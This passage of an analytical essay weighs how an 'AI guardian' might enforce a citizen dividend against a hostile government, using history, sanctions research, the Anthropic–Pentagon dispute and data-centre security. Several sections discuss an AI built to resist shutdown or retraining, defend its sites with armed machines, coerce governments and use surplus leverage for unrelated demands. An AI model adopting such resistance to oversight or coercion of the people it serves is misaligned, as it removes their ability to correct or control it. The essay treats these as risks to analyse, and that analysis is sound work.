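In 1880 the creditors accepted a cut in interest on the main debt from 7 to 4 percent, and Egypt then paid fairly reliably, using about half its revenue. Resentment of foreign control helped bring an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, to power. In 1882 Britain bombarded Alexandria, defeated Urabi's army and occupied the country. The last British troops left in 1956. The debt was only part of the reason for the occupation, since Britain also cared about the Suez Canal, but the commission had given Europeans a stake in who governed Egypt.

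The Ottoman Empire defaulted in the mid-1870s after spending its loans mainly on current expenses, according to *Düyun-ı Umumiye İdaresi ve Osmanlı iktisadi üzerine etkileri*, a Turkish thesis. In 1881 it agreed to a Public Debt Administration run by its creditors, who cut the debt by roughly half. The Administration collected taxes on salt, stamps, spirits, fish and silk, as well as the income from tobacco, and paid bondholders regularly until the First World War.

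The Ottoman Public Debt Administration later also collected revenue for railway companies and acted as an intermediary for European investors. doc.surf's *Ottoman Public Debt Administration* puts its staff at 9,000 at its peak, more than the empire's finance ministry. But it never governed the empire. The sultan had agreed to it partly because he wanted to borrow again, so the arrangement was less violent than Egypt's, though the empire had just lost a war and could refuse little.

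Force worked fastest in Venezuela. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports over unpaid debts and damage to their citizens' property in its civil wars. They captured or sank much of its small navy and shelled its forts. By February President Cipriano Castro had agreed to hand over 30 percent of the customs revenue from two main ports. If Venezuela missed payments, Belgian officials would take over the customs there.

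Arbitrators awarded much less than the creditors had claimed, and Venezuela paid over the following years. The Belgians never had to come, so foreign control spread least in this case. But in 1904 a tribunal in The Hague ruled that the three blockading powers should be paid before creditors that had sent no warships, which gave future creditors a reason to send them.

President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to keep European navies out of the Caribbean, so in 1905 American officials took over customs collection in the Dominican Republic, which was also in default. They gave 45 percent of the revenue to the Dominican government and set aside the rest for creditors. A treaty confirmed the receivership in 1907, and creditors settled for about half the face value of their claims. The treaty also forbade the government to increase its debt without American consent. When US Marines occupied the country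 in 1916, the American commander cited a breach of that clause as justification. The occupation lasted until 1924 and the receivership until 1941.

In all four cases the creditors used a revenue stream as the kind of pledge Schelling describes. A navy can't blockade a country every month, but a few officials in a customs house can take a share of every cargo. An armed guardian might do best to use force in the same way, acting as a custodian with guards who hold a source of income, such as the power stations that supply the automated factories.

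### Did the sanctions work?

In *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010) studied the effects of "supersanctions", or extreme penalties for default, from 1870 to 1913. These penalties were either gunboat diplomacy or "fiscal house arrest", meaning foreign control of a government's finances. Mitchener and Weidenmier found that countries managed their budgets better after a supersanction and spent no additional time in default. The estimated probability of default on their new bonds also fell sharply.

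Trade data suggest that these penalties were unusually severe. In *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (2004), the same two economists used nearly 9,000 bilateral trade pairs and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and distance. If creditor countries had routinely punished defaulters with trade sanctions, trade between them should have fallen below the prediction after a default. It generally didn't, and the only statistically significant decline came where creditors had used gunboat diplomacy.

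This is fairly good evidence that outsiders with enough force can make a government pay, but weaker evidence that force alone did so. The Ottoman and Dominican settlements cut the debts when foreigners took over the revenue, which made the debts easier to pay. Creditors probably also chose targets they could control easily, such as small states that raised most of their money at a few ports, and a state with machines for soldiers would be very different from those.

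The politics would also differ, because Egyptians and Dominicans paid taxes so that foreigners could receive interest, while the guardian would collect money for the residents themselves. Residents who had not voted to end the dividend might welcome a guardian that took over the power stations.

### Exclusion instead of violence

States mostly enforce rules against each other without military force. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011) argues that law can work by denying lawbreakers "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". The World Trade Organization has "no jailhouse, no bail bondsmen", according to a line quoted in their short summary of the paper (*Outcasting*, Opinio Juris, 2011). When a member breaks the rules, the organisation lets other members withdraw trade benefits from it.

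States can enforce a treaty by withholding benefits other than the one it protects. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which no country can stop another from enjoying. Its members therefore trade certain chemicals only with each other, and can suspend a violator's trading rights. Dividend-paying states that formed a treaty might similarly suspend a member's access to chips or software if it stopped paying.

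Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion favours the powerful, because weak states often need the offender too much to punish it. After Antigua won a case over internet gambling, arbitrators let it suspend intellectual property obligations to the United States worth $21m a year. Antigua hadn't used this right by 2011. The United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports, so Antigua had more to lose from a dispute.

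Exclusion also does little to a country that receives few benefits from others. Their example is Burma, which had already isolated itself so much that other states had almost nothing left to withdraw.

An automated state could be in the same position even if it were rich. Suppose exclusion from world trade would cost the country in the running example $150bn a year, and there is an 80 percent chance that other states would impose it and keep it up. The expected loss is $120bn a year, slightly more than the $100bn the government gains by diverting the dividend. The gain and expected loss are closer if the government seizes the fund. A secure government (δ = 0.95) would value a permanent loss of $150bn a year at $3tn. Allowing for the 80 percent chance, the expected loss is $2.4tn, slightly less than the $2.5tn it could seize.

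If the country's own machines can replace most imports, and exclusion costs only $20bn a year, the expected loss falls to $16bn, which is too small to deter either diversion or seizure.

Few countries are likely to get that far soon. Food and electricity are easier to produce at home than advanced chips, which depend on suppliers in several countries. But a government could stockpile chips before it stopped the dividend. If the machines ran for five years before they needed new parts, a government that might soon fall would care little about losing access to new chips.

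### What an AI could withhold

A guardian that ran part of the economy could impose exclusion from inside the country by withdrawing services the government needs. Schelling compares this kind of pressure to a landlord turning off the water and electricity instead of dragging the tenant out. The pressure builds slowly, and no single moment provokes a violent response.

His historical example is from June 1945, when French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. President Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it withdrew without an American attack.

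Suppose the guardian runs the systems behind half of the country's $1tn annual output. Stopping them all would cost the country about $42bn a month, and after about ten weeks the loss would exceed a full year's dividends. If the government could install a replacement in six weeks, it would lose only about $58bn and come out ahead within the first year. The guardian's power would therefore depend on how hard it was to replace, and a government planning a breach would start by training another AI.

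Such a stoppage would also hurt the residents, who would lose their dividend and perhaps their electricity, while ministers would probably have generators. The guardian could confine the stoppage to ministries and official residences. This would do less economic damage, but more of it would fall on the people who made the decision.

Withdrawal can also turn into a physical contest. Hathaway and Shapiro note that exclusion needs no violence when the benefit depends only on those who withhold it, as in a trade boycott, but may need violence when the outcast can take the benefit anyway. For instance, a port can forbid an unsafe oil tanker to sail, but the crew may leave unless somebody detains the ship. Truman's supplies were under American control, but the guardian's power stations and data centres would be within reach of the government's police, who could escort new engineers inside. The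 guardian would then have to give up the buildings or defend them.

To defend buildings, an AI guardian would need its own armed machines, or enough influence over the state's machines to keep them from attacking. Either would also let it arrest ministers or besiege the capital, and the government would have to plan for that possibility.

### Promising not to use it

An armed guardian would frighten even governments that had no intention of touching the dividend, so it would have to convince them that it would use force only to protect the dividend. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States, if it alone acquired very powerful AI, could persuade rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival. Without that assurance, rivals might start a war to stop it from acquiring the AI.

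Restraining a country with the threat of a penalty has two main difficulties. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the country today may be trivial to it after AI has multiplied its power. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Both difficulties would also apply to a guardian. It might outgrow any penalty its founders had set, and learning or retraining might alter its goals.

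In their simplest model, a state commits to losing m if it breaks its promise of restraint, and an aggressive state would gain V by breaking it. The promise holds if m is at least V. This is essentially the binding condition with p = 1, meaning the enforcer is certain to act. Losses that the state incurs whatever it does later don't help, because an aggressive state would accept them too, wait until it was strong enough and then attack.

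Patell and Guest discuss three speculative ways to make restraint believable:

- **Escrow.** A state keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. The host can seize or destroy the chips if the state breaks its promise.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons with built-in limits, such as weapons that can fire only after an attack or only within a certain area.
- **Automatic degradation.** Some of the state's own important assets lock or shut down if it breaks its promise.

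Active shields seem the most useful for a guardian. A robot can determine its location much more reliably than it can judge who started a fight, so founders could build guards that stop working outside the fund's land. Such guards would lower the government's chance of a successful seizure without threatening the capital, but they couldn't compel a government to resume payments it had stopped elsewhere.

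Founders could also use automatic degradation against later governments by making state computers lock if a dividend goes unpaid. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that an automatic penalty between states still needs other states to carry it out.

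Patell and Guest also worry that a country that can bind itself becomes easier to coerce, since rivals can press it to make commitments it shouldn't make. The same danger applies to a guardian. A general who held the capital for a week could force the guardian's operators to protect the army's pay as strongly as the dividend. Without a guardian, that promise would probably lapse when the general fell. Patell and Guest warn that a method for fixing an AI's behaviour indefinitely could lock in bad or malicious principles as easily as good ones.

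### Whether to arm the guardian

The argument for force is that no other means considered so far works against a self-sufficient state. Such a state can ignore foreign judges, live without imports and print a new currency, but it can't ignore an army that can remove its leaders. If the founders expect full automation and a government willing to break any law, they have to either arm the guardian or accept that the government can stop the dividend.

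Error is a serious objection to using force, even if the guardian is very accurate. Suppose it checks the payments every month and mistakes a technical fault for a breach once in a thousand checks. If it responded to every alarm with force, it would have a 45 percent chance of attacking an innocent government at least once in 50 years, or 600 checks. The founders could require several people to confirm a breach first, but a hostile government would try to arrest or bribe them. Patell and Guest see the same trade-off in automatic penalties, where a way to call off the punishment also gives the offender a way to escape it.

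Conflict can escalate when both sides are armed and neither can be sure of surviving the other's first strike. A government that hears a rumour of an attack may strike the guardian at once, and a guardian that detects the government preparing to strike may attack first, although both would have preferred to leave things as they were. Foreign states might also join in, as Britain did in Egypt, and stay for reasons of their own.

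Courts make mistakes too, but other courts can often correct them in time. An appeals court threw out the $16.1bn YPF judgment before Argentina had paid it. If an armed guardian removed a government by mistake, a court could rule against the guardian but could not make it obey.

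## Where the guardian's computers stand

Whether or not it was armed, the guardian would run on computers in some state's territory. A government that could reach those computers could unplug them before it missed a payment, without having to beat the guardian in court or in battle. This would reduce p in the binding condition to zero.

The guardian's weights would be easy to hide, because a trillion of them at one byte each fit on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model is much harder to hide. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes, and needs liquid cooling. The host state can interfere with everything such a machine depends on.

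| What the guardian needs | How the host can cut it off | How the host can seize or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Block imports of replacements | Confiscate them, or attach equipment that reads their memory |
| Power | Disconnect the site and stop fuel deliveries | Take over the supply and set conditions for restoring it |
| Cooling | Shut off the water or the pumps | Ration it, so that the guardian runs slowly |
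| Network links | Cut cables or order operators to block traffic | Intercept messages or send false data |
| Maintenance | Keep out engineers and spare parts | Send its own engineers to install altered software |
| Legal owner | Dissolve the company or freeze its accounts | Replace the directors, who can then give lawful orders |
| Staff | Arrest or expel them | Bribe or threaten them for passwords |

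### Shutdown, theft and alteration

If the host switches the guardian off, people will notice quickly, and a copy in another country can take over.

Theft of the weights is harder to notice, because the original keeps running as before. The host, or a hostile government that buys the stolen copy, can privately rehearse a confrontation with it thousands of times. Either might find a forged bank statement that convinces the guardian that June's payments have gone out. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file, so the founders would have to assume from then on that the government knew how the guardian would react.

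Altering the guardian is the most dangerous thing a host could do. A host that secretly retrained or replaced the guardian would gain its passwords to the fund and, if the founders had armed it, its robots. The host would then control the L that the founders had created to restrain a government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a government and an AI company fought publicly over limits on a model the government was already using. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic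 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national security, to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

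Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivering it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites reports that the military kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran after the ban, because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. The government's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic no say over how it was used.

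The dispute hadn't ended by late November. The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

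The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

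The appeals ruling concerns military purchasing, so it doesn't settle what a government may do to a guardian. But its reasoning would help a hostile government. The majority treated restrictions that a supplier builds into a model as a legitimate reason for the state to distrust it, and a guardian consists almost entirely of such restrictions. Founders would be unwise to run the guardian on the home government's computers, or to rely on a contract to limit what the operator does with it.

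### Orders to cloud companies

Founders who rented computers abroad would depend on the cloud company's government as well as the host country's. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

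Earlier that year the United States had imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

The law can also force a company to hand over data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must obey valid US demands for data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A guardian in an American company's data centre in Finland would therefore be exposed to orders from both Finnish and US authorities. Owning the machines would remove the need for a cloud company, but the Finnish police would still have authority over them.

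### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Even a willing host may be unable to keep the computers running. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that emergency crews switched off site power and generators. Water used to fight the fires did further damage.

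AWS divides each of its regions into several "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to back each other up. In April, the failure of a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS acknowledged in September that it could not recover data customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

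The Emirates are reconsidering their plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, and will probably replace it with a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists protections that officials are considering, including missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and rooms inside mountains. Iran threatened the campus in April. Two people familiar with the project said it stands near an air base that hosts American troops.

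Founders should therefore consider a host's enemies as well as its laws. The Gulf data centres were damaged in a war that had nothing to do with most of AWS's customers. A hostile government with drones could also deliberately attack the guardian abroad, but it would be attacking the host state too. The host's likely response adds to L if the host cares enough about the site to fight over it.

### Data embassies

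Estonia keeps copies of its population and land registers in a Luxembourg data centre because it fears that an invasion or a cyberattack could destroy the originals. The two governments signed a treaty in 2017 because ordinary diplomatic law did not clearly cover a server room with no diplomats in it. The treaty makes the rooms inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's consent. It also protects the equipment and data from search and seizure. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

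A data embassy in this form wouldn't suit the guardian, because it protects a state's data from outsiders while the state's current government holds the right to let people in. If founders put the guardian in their own country's data embassy, a hostile government would inherit that right and could send in its engineers with Luxembourg's permission.

The founders would need another party, such as an international organisation, to hold the protection. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which belongs to central banks, has an agreement with Switzerland that makes its premises inviolable. The founders could try to create a similar body to own the guardian's computers. They would need other states to join it and to hold enough votes to stop the home government from dissolving the body or dismissing its staff.

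A host can break such a treaty. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president, Jorge Glas, who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, but Glas remained in an Ecuadorian prison. If police raided the guardian's server room, its owner could likewise complain, sue and persuade friendly states to impose sanctions. But the police would have the machines within an hour, probably years before the lawsuit ended.

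States still respect embassies most of the time, because each has embassies of its own abroad and other governments remember a raid. A host that depended on income from storing other countries' data would have a further reason to keep the treaty. Even a breakable treaty is useful as long as the hostile government can't offer the host more than the host would lose by breaking it.

### Computers in orbit and under the sea

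A few companies are trying to put data centres in orbit, where police can't easily go. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip, which then ran a small Google language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

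Putting the guardian's computers in orbit would protect them well against physical tampering, because few people could reach them. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in weapons tests. But whoever controls the satellite by radio can shut it down or upload different software. Satellites in low orbit also usually last about five years, so the guardian would need regular launches to replace them. A state could refuse to license those launches and wait for the satellites to fail.

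Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Satellites' ground equipment is also vulnerable. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a Viasat communications satellite, without damaging the satellite.

Computers can run reliably under the sea. In 2018 Microsoft sank a container of 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland, and over two years they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft didn't continue the project, but Chinese companies have built commercial versions off Hainan and Shanghai. These data centres get their power and network links through cables from the shore, so the coastal state can disconnect them from land. It also controls the waters they stand in. A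 site far out at sea would need longer cables or its own power station, and its owner would still live under some government.

### More copies and more places to steal from

The usual protection against losing a computer is to keep copies elsewhere, as MacAskill recommends for an AI that enforces a constitution. Copies protect well against destruction, but each one gives a thief another place to try. Suppose that each site has a 10 percent chance of destruction each year and a 2 percent chance that somebody steals or alters its copy, and that these events are independent.

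| Number of copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that somebody steals or alters at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 64% |

On these numbers, founders gain a lot from the second and third copies and almost nothing from the fiftieth. The figures for destruction understate the risk if the sites are close together, as AWS's were in Bahrain. If a war with a 5 percent chance of breaking out would destroy every site, even 50 copies leave at least a 5 percent chance of losing them all. Three copies on different continents would be much safer than ten in the same region.

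Encryption makes the dormant copies safer, since a stolen file is useless to a thief without the key. A running copy has to decrypt its weights to use them. The founders could therefore run the guardian at two or three sites and keep encrypted spares elsewhere, though there would be some delay before a spare could take over.

Digital signatures help detect changes to the guardian's weights. The founders compute a hash of the original weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. They sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether a file of weights is the original. But the host could show an inspector the original file while running another one. Some chips can certify which software they are running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which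 extracted such keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a host state has.

A stronger check would let outsiders compare what the guardian does with what the original would have done. For instance, a foreign bank that held part of the dividend fund could keep its own signed copy of the original. When the guardian sent an order, the bank would give its copy the same information and refuse the order if the copy decided differently. This would catch a guardian that a host had retrained. It wouldn't catch false information that misled both copies, or a flaw in the original, which only a differently built guardian might notice. Somebody could also steal the bank's copy.

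These checks become harder if the guardian learns, because its weights then change for legitimate reasons and no longer match the old signature. MacAskill's fourth step, as Forethought summarises it, is to reload the original to check whether later versions have kept its goals. The original could probably identify a successor that no longer had the dividend as a goal. After thirty years, it might also reject changes that its founders would have welcomed, because it would have no information about the banks, laws or currencies that had appeared since. The simplest solution is to keep the weights fixed and give the guardian new information as text, although a host could tamper with that text too.

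### Independence from one state

People have tried to run computers outside the control of any state. HavenCo opened a data centre in 2000 on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast that its occupants claim as an independent country. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. A guardian would need far more than HavenCo did, including advanced chips that come from only a few suppliers. The governments that control those supplies can set terms even for rich customers. According to The Straits Times, the United Arab Emirates cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

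Total independence therefore looks out of reach for now. Independence from the home government is more realistic, because it requires only one host with working machines that prefers to leave the guardian alone. If copies ran in three countries that disliked each other, the home government would have to win over all three to switch the guardian off, but only one to get a copy of the weights.

How well this works depends on which state the guardian must bind. A small country that imports its chips and has little influence abroad might be unable to reach a guardian running in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil. The United States could threaten all three hosts with sanctions, give orders to the cloud companies and stop the supply of new chips. A guardian that had to bind the American government would have very few safe places to run, and most of them would be in countries that wanted to use it against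 the United States.

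## Whether enforcement power can be kept to one purpose

A country that hosted the guardian could use it against the United States only if the guardian's power could be used for something besides enforcing the dividend. Political scientists use the term "fungibility" for how far power acquired for one purpose can be used for another. The founders would want the guardian's power to be as close to non-fungible as possible, ideally able to make a government pay the dividend but not do anything else.

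### Baldwin and Art on fungibility

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin argues that power is specific to a situation. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. Baldwin compares a strong state that fails to get its way to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He argues that a proper description of power therefore has to state who is influencing whom, and to do what.

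Baldwin thinks no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money, which lets the owner of an oil field sell it and buy a factory. He proposes that analysts assume power doesn't carry over from one purpose to another until somebody shows that it does.

Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defends the opposite view, that military force carries over into other matters. He returned to the dispute in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). According to *Fungibility of military power and imperatives for small nations*, realists in international relations tend to think force carries over, and liberals tend to doubt it. One reason to expect it to carry over is that soldiers can seize other sources of power, such as a bank or a tax office. Egypt's debt commission, backed by gunboats, began with a few earmarked taxes and helped bring the whole budget under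 foreign supervision.

Even Baldwin's view isn't very reassuring about a guardian. He accepts that some resources carry over between purposes better than others, and expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank high. A guardian might have all four, since it could control a large fund, wait for decades and keep records on every resident, and its designers would have tried hard to make its threats believable. Baldwin was also advising people who estimate the power of existing states. Founders about to build a guardian they may be unable to switch off have more reason than they do to assume that its power will carry over.

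### Using the same threat for another demand

Suppose the guardian can impose an expected loss, p × L, of $120bn a year, which is enough to deter a government from diverting the $100bn dividend. The guardian could also threaten the same loss unless the government closed a rival AI company. If closing the company would cost the government $30bn a year, a government that counted only money would comply. The guardian could get any concession whose cost, C, was below $120bn a year in the same way.

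It couldn't always get the concession and protect the dividend too. A government that expects to suffer the penalty anyway has no reason to go on paying residents, so by refusing everything it saves C and also gains B from stopping the dividend. The guardian gets both only if

p × L > B + C.

| Government's yearly gain from stopping the dividend (B) | Limit on the extra concession (C) |
|---|---|
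| $100bn | $20bn |
| $50bn | $70bn |
| Nothing, because it wants to pay | $120bn |

The guardian therefore has the most spare power over a government that was happy to pay. The founders could try to keep p × L only slightly above B, but they don't know how tempted future governments will be. If they give the guardian enough power to bind a government that would gain $200bn a year by breaking its commitment, the guardian can take about another $100bn a year from a government that would gain only $100bn.

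This argument assumes that the guardian can choose when to carry out its threat. If the penalty happened automatically, and only after a missed payment, the guardian couldn't use it to close a company. This is a good objection if engineers can build such a mechanism. But somebody would still have to report whether the payment was missed, and could lie.

The argument also assumes that the government can't tell which demands are really about the dividend. Sometimes it can, since a demand to close a newspaper has nothing to do with June's payments. But a guardian might claim that a larger army threatened the fund, or that a tax cut would exhaust it in ten years, and it might be right. Even a guardian that cared only about the dividend could sincerely object to either. And a government that recognises a pretext still faces the $120bn loss. Recognition helps mainly when the penalty requires the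 cooperation of banks, host states or engineers, who can refuse, which lowers p for that demand.

Finally, the argument assumes that nobody punishes misuse, but residents might turn against the guardian and hosts might stop protecting it. A guardian that cared only about the dividend would have reason to avoid this, because it would need their help later. However, this deterrent requires that residents and hosts be able to act against the guardian, and the founders would have built it to survive a government's attempts to do so.

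Baldwin would add that governments don't value everything in money. Ministers might refuse to surrender territory whatever the penalty, so a $120bn threat wouldn't secure every concession valued at less than $120bn. It could still secure a great many contracts, appointments and laws.

### Payment networks as sanctions tools

Banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, in 1973 to standardise the messages they send each other about international payments. They didn't intend it as a weapon. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records and used them to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of Iran's nuclear programme, under an EU order and strong American pressure. In 2022 the EU made it disconnect several Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

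Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, use SWIFT and the internet to explain how a state can exploit a network. Many networks grow around a few central hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can collect information from it or deny others access. They call denying access the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

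Governments with power over SWIFT, not its managers, chose these new uses. A guardian that didn't want to misuse its position could likewise become a sanctions tool for whoever could give it orders, and its payment records would be useful to them even if it never blocked anyone's money.

The uses of SWIFT all related to security, which gives Baldwin's view some support. Farrell and Newman also chose cases that differ in how much legal authority the United States had and whether it had domestic institutions to use that authority. A state at the center of a network doesn't automatically have the power to exploit it, so founders might do some good by denying both the guardian and the host the legal authority to block anyone's payments.

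Overuse does lead other countries to look for alternatives. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions that reached foreign firms with no American presence. Britain, France and Germany had supported the deal, and in 2019 they set up Instex, a channel for trading with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Baldwin measures dependence by what a country would have to give up to do without something, and few European companies were willing to give up American business for Iranian business. A government that depended on a guardian's payment system might similarly put up with misuse for years before it had a replacement.

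### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would deliberately give the government both dividends from AI companies and power over them. Any company with more than $200m of yearly revenue from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of it. The new shares would match the company's existing classes of stock, so the government would get votes wherever other owners had them.

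A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast these votes and choose as many company directors as the shares allowed. The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition between AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals against a company's financial interests without legal liability.

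Congress would decide whether to appropriate the yearly payout, which the bill sets at 5 percent of the fund's average market value minus running costs. It could spend the money on health care, education, housing or the environment instead of paying residents, so a dividend would compete with other spending much as Alaska's does. The commission wouldn't pay a dividend, which isn't one of the five goals, and it would keep its votes even if residents received nothing.

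Sanders regards the wider power as a benefit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports him saying that commissioners could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) objects that the bill creates "an entirely new regulatory regime". Sanders and his critics agree that the shares would do more than provide an income.

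These two uses of the shares could conflict. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7tn at current valuations, so a 5 percent annual payout would be $350bn, or just over $1,000 per person. If the commission blocked profitable automation to save jobs and share prices fell by a tenth, the payout would fall by about $35bn, or roughly $100 per person. People might reasonably accept that loss, but their dividends would be paying for labour policy.

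The votes could also help protect the payout. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable. Because private owners would hold the other half of the shares, the companies would have to distribute $700bn for the fund to receive $350bn. The commission could press reluctant boards to pay, which an owner without votes could not do.

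The bill would punish a company that underpaid the tax by giving the commission more votes. The penalty would be based on a government stake of 60 percent instead of 50. The company with 100 original shares would then owe 150 new ones, and the commission would have outright control.

The bill restricts the commission by requiring it to publish its votes every quarter and barring it from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That limit on removal looks doubtful now that the Supreme Court lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president who controlled the commission could pressure every large AI company in the country. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake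 in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress.

### Designs that narrow the power

If the guardian held only non-voting shares, it would receive income from companies without the power to run them. It could still reward or punish a company by buying or selling its shares, and it would have little defence against managers who stopped distributing profits. The New York Stock Exchange's rules on preferred shares suggest a compromise. Owners of these shares usually cannot elect directors, but they should get the right to elect at least two after the company misses the equivalent of six quarterly dividends. TAG24 notes that Norway's fund holds at most 10 percent of any public company, which also limits its power.

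The founders could also pass the votes to residents. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) points out that people who invest through funds typically let asset managers vote for them, often with little direct input. Ten million residents might likewise hand their votes back to the guardian.

An automatic payout would stop the guardian from bargaining with the money, for example by withholding it from a province until it elected somebody else. But whoever controlled the list of residents could still remove people from it. The founders would also lose the option of suspending payments as a defence against confiscatory taxes, unless they wrote that rule into the payout too.

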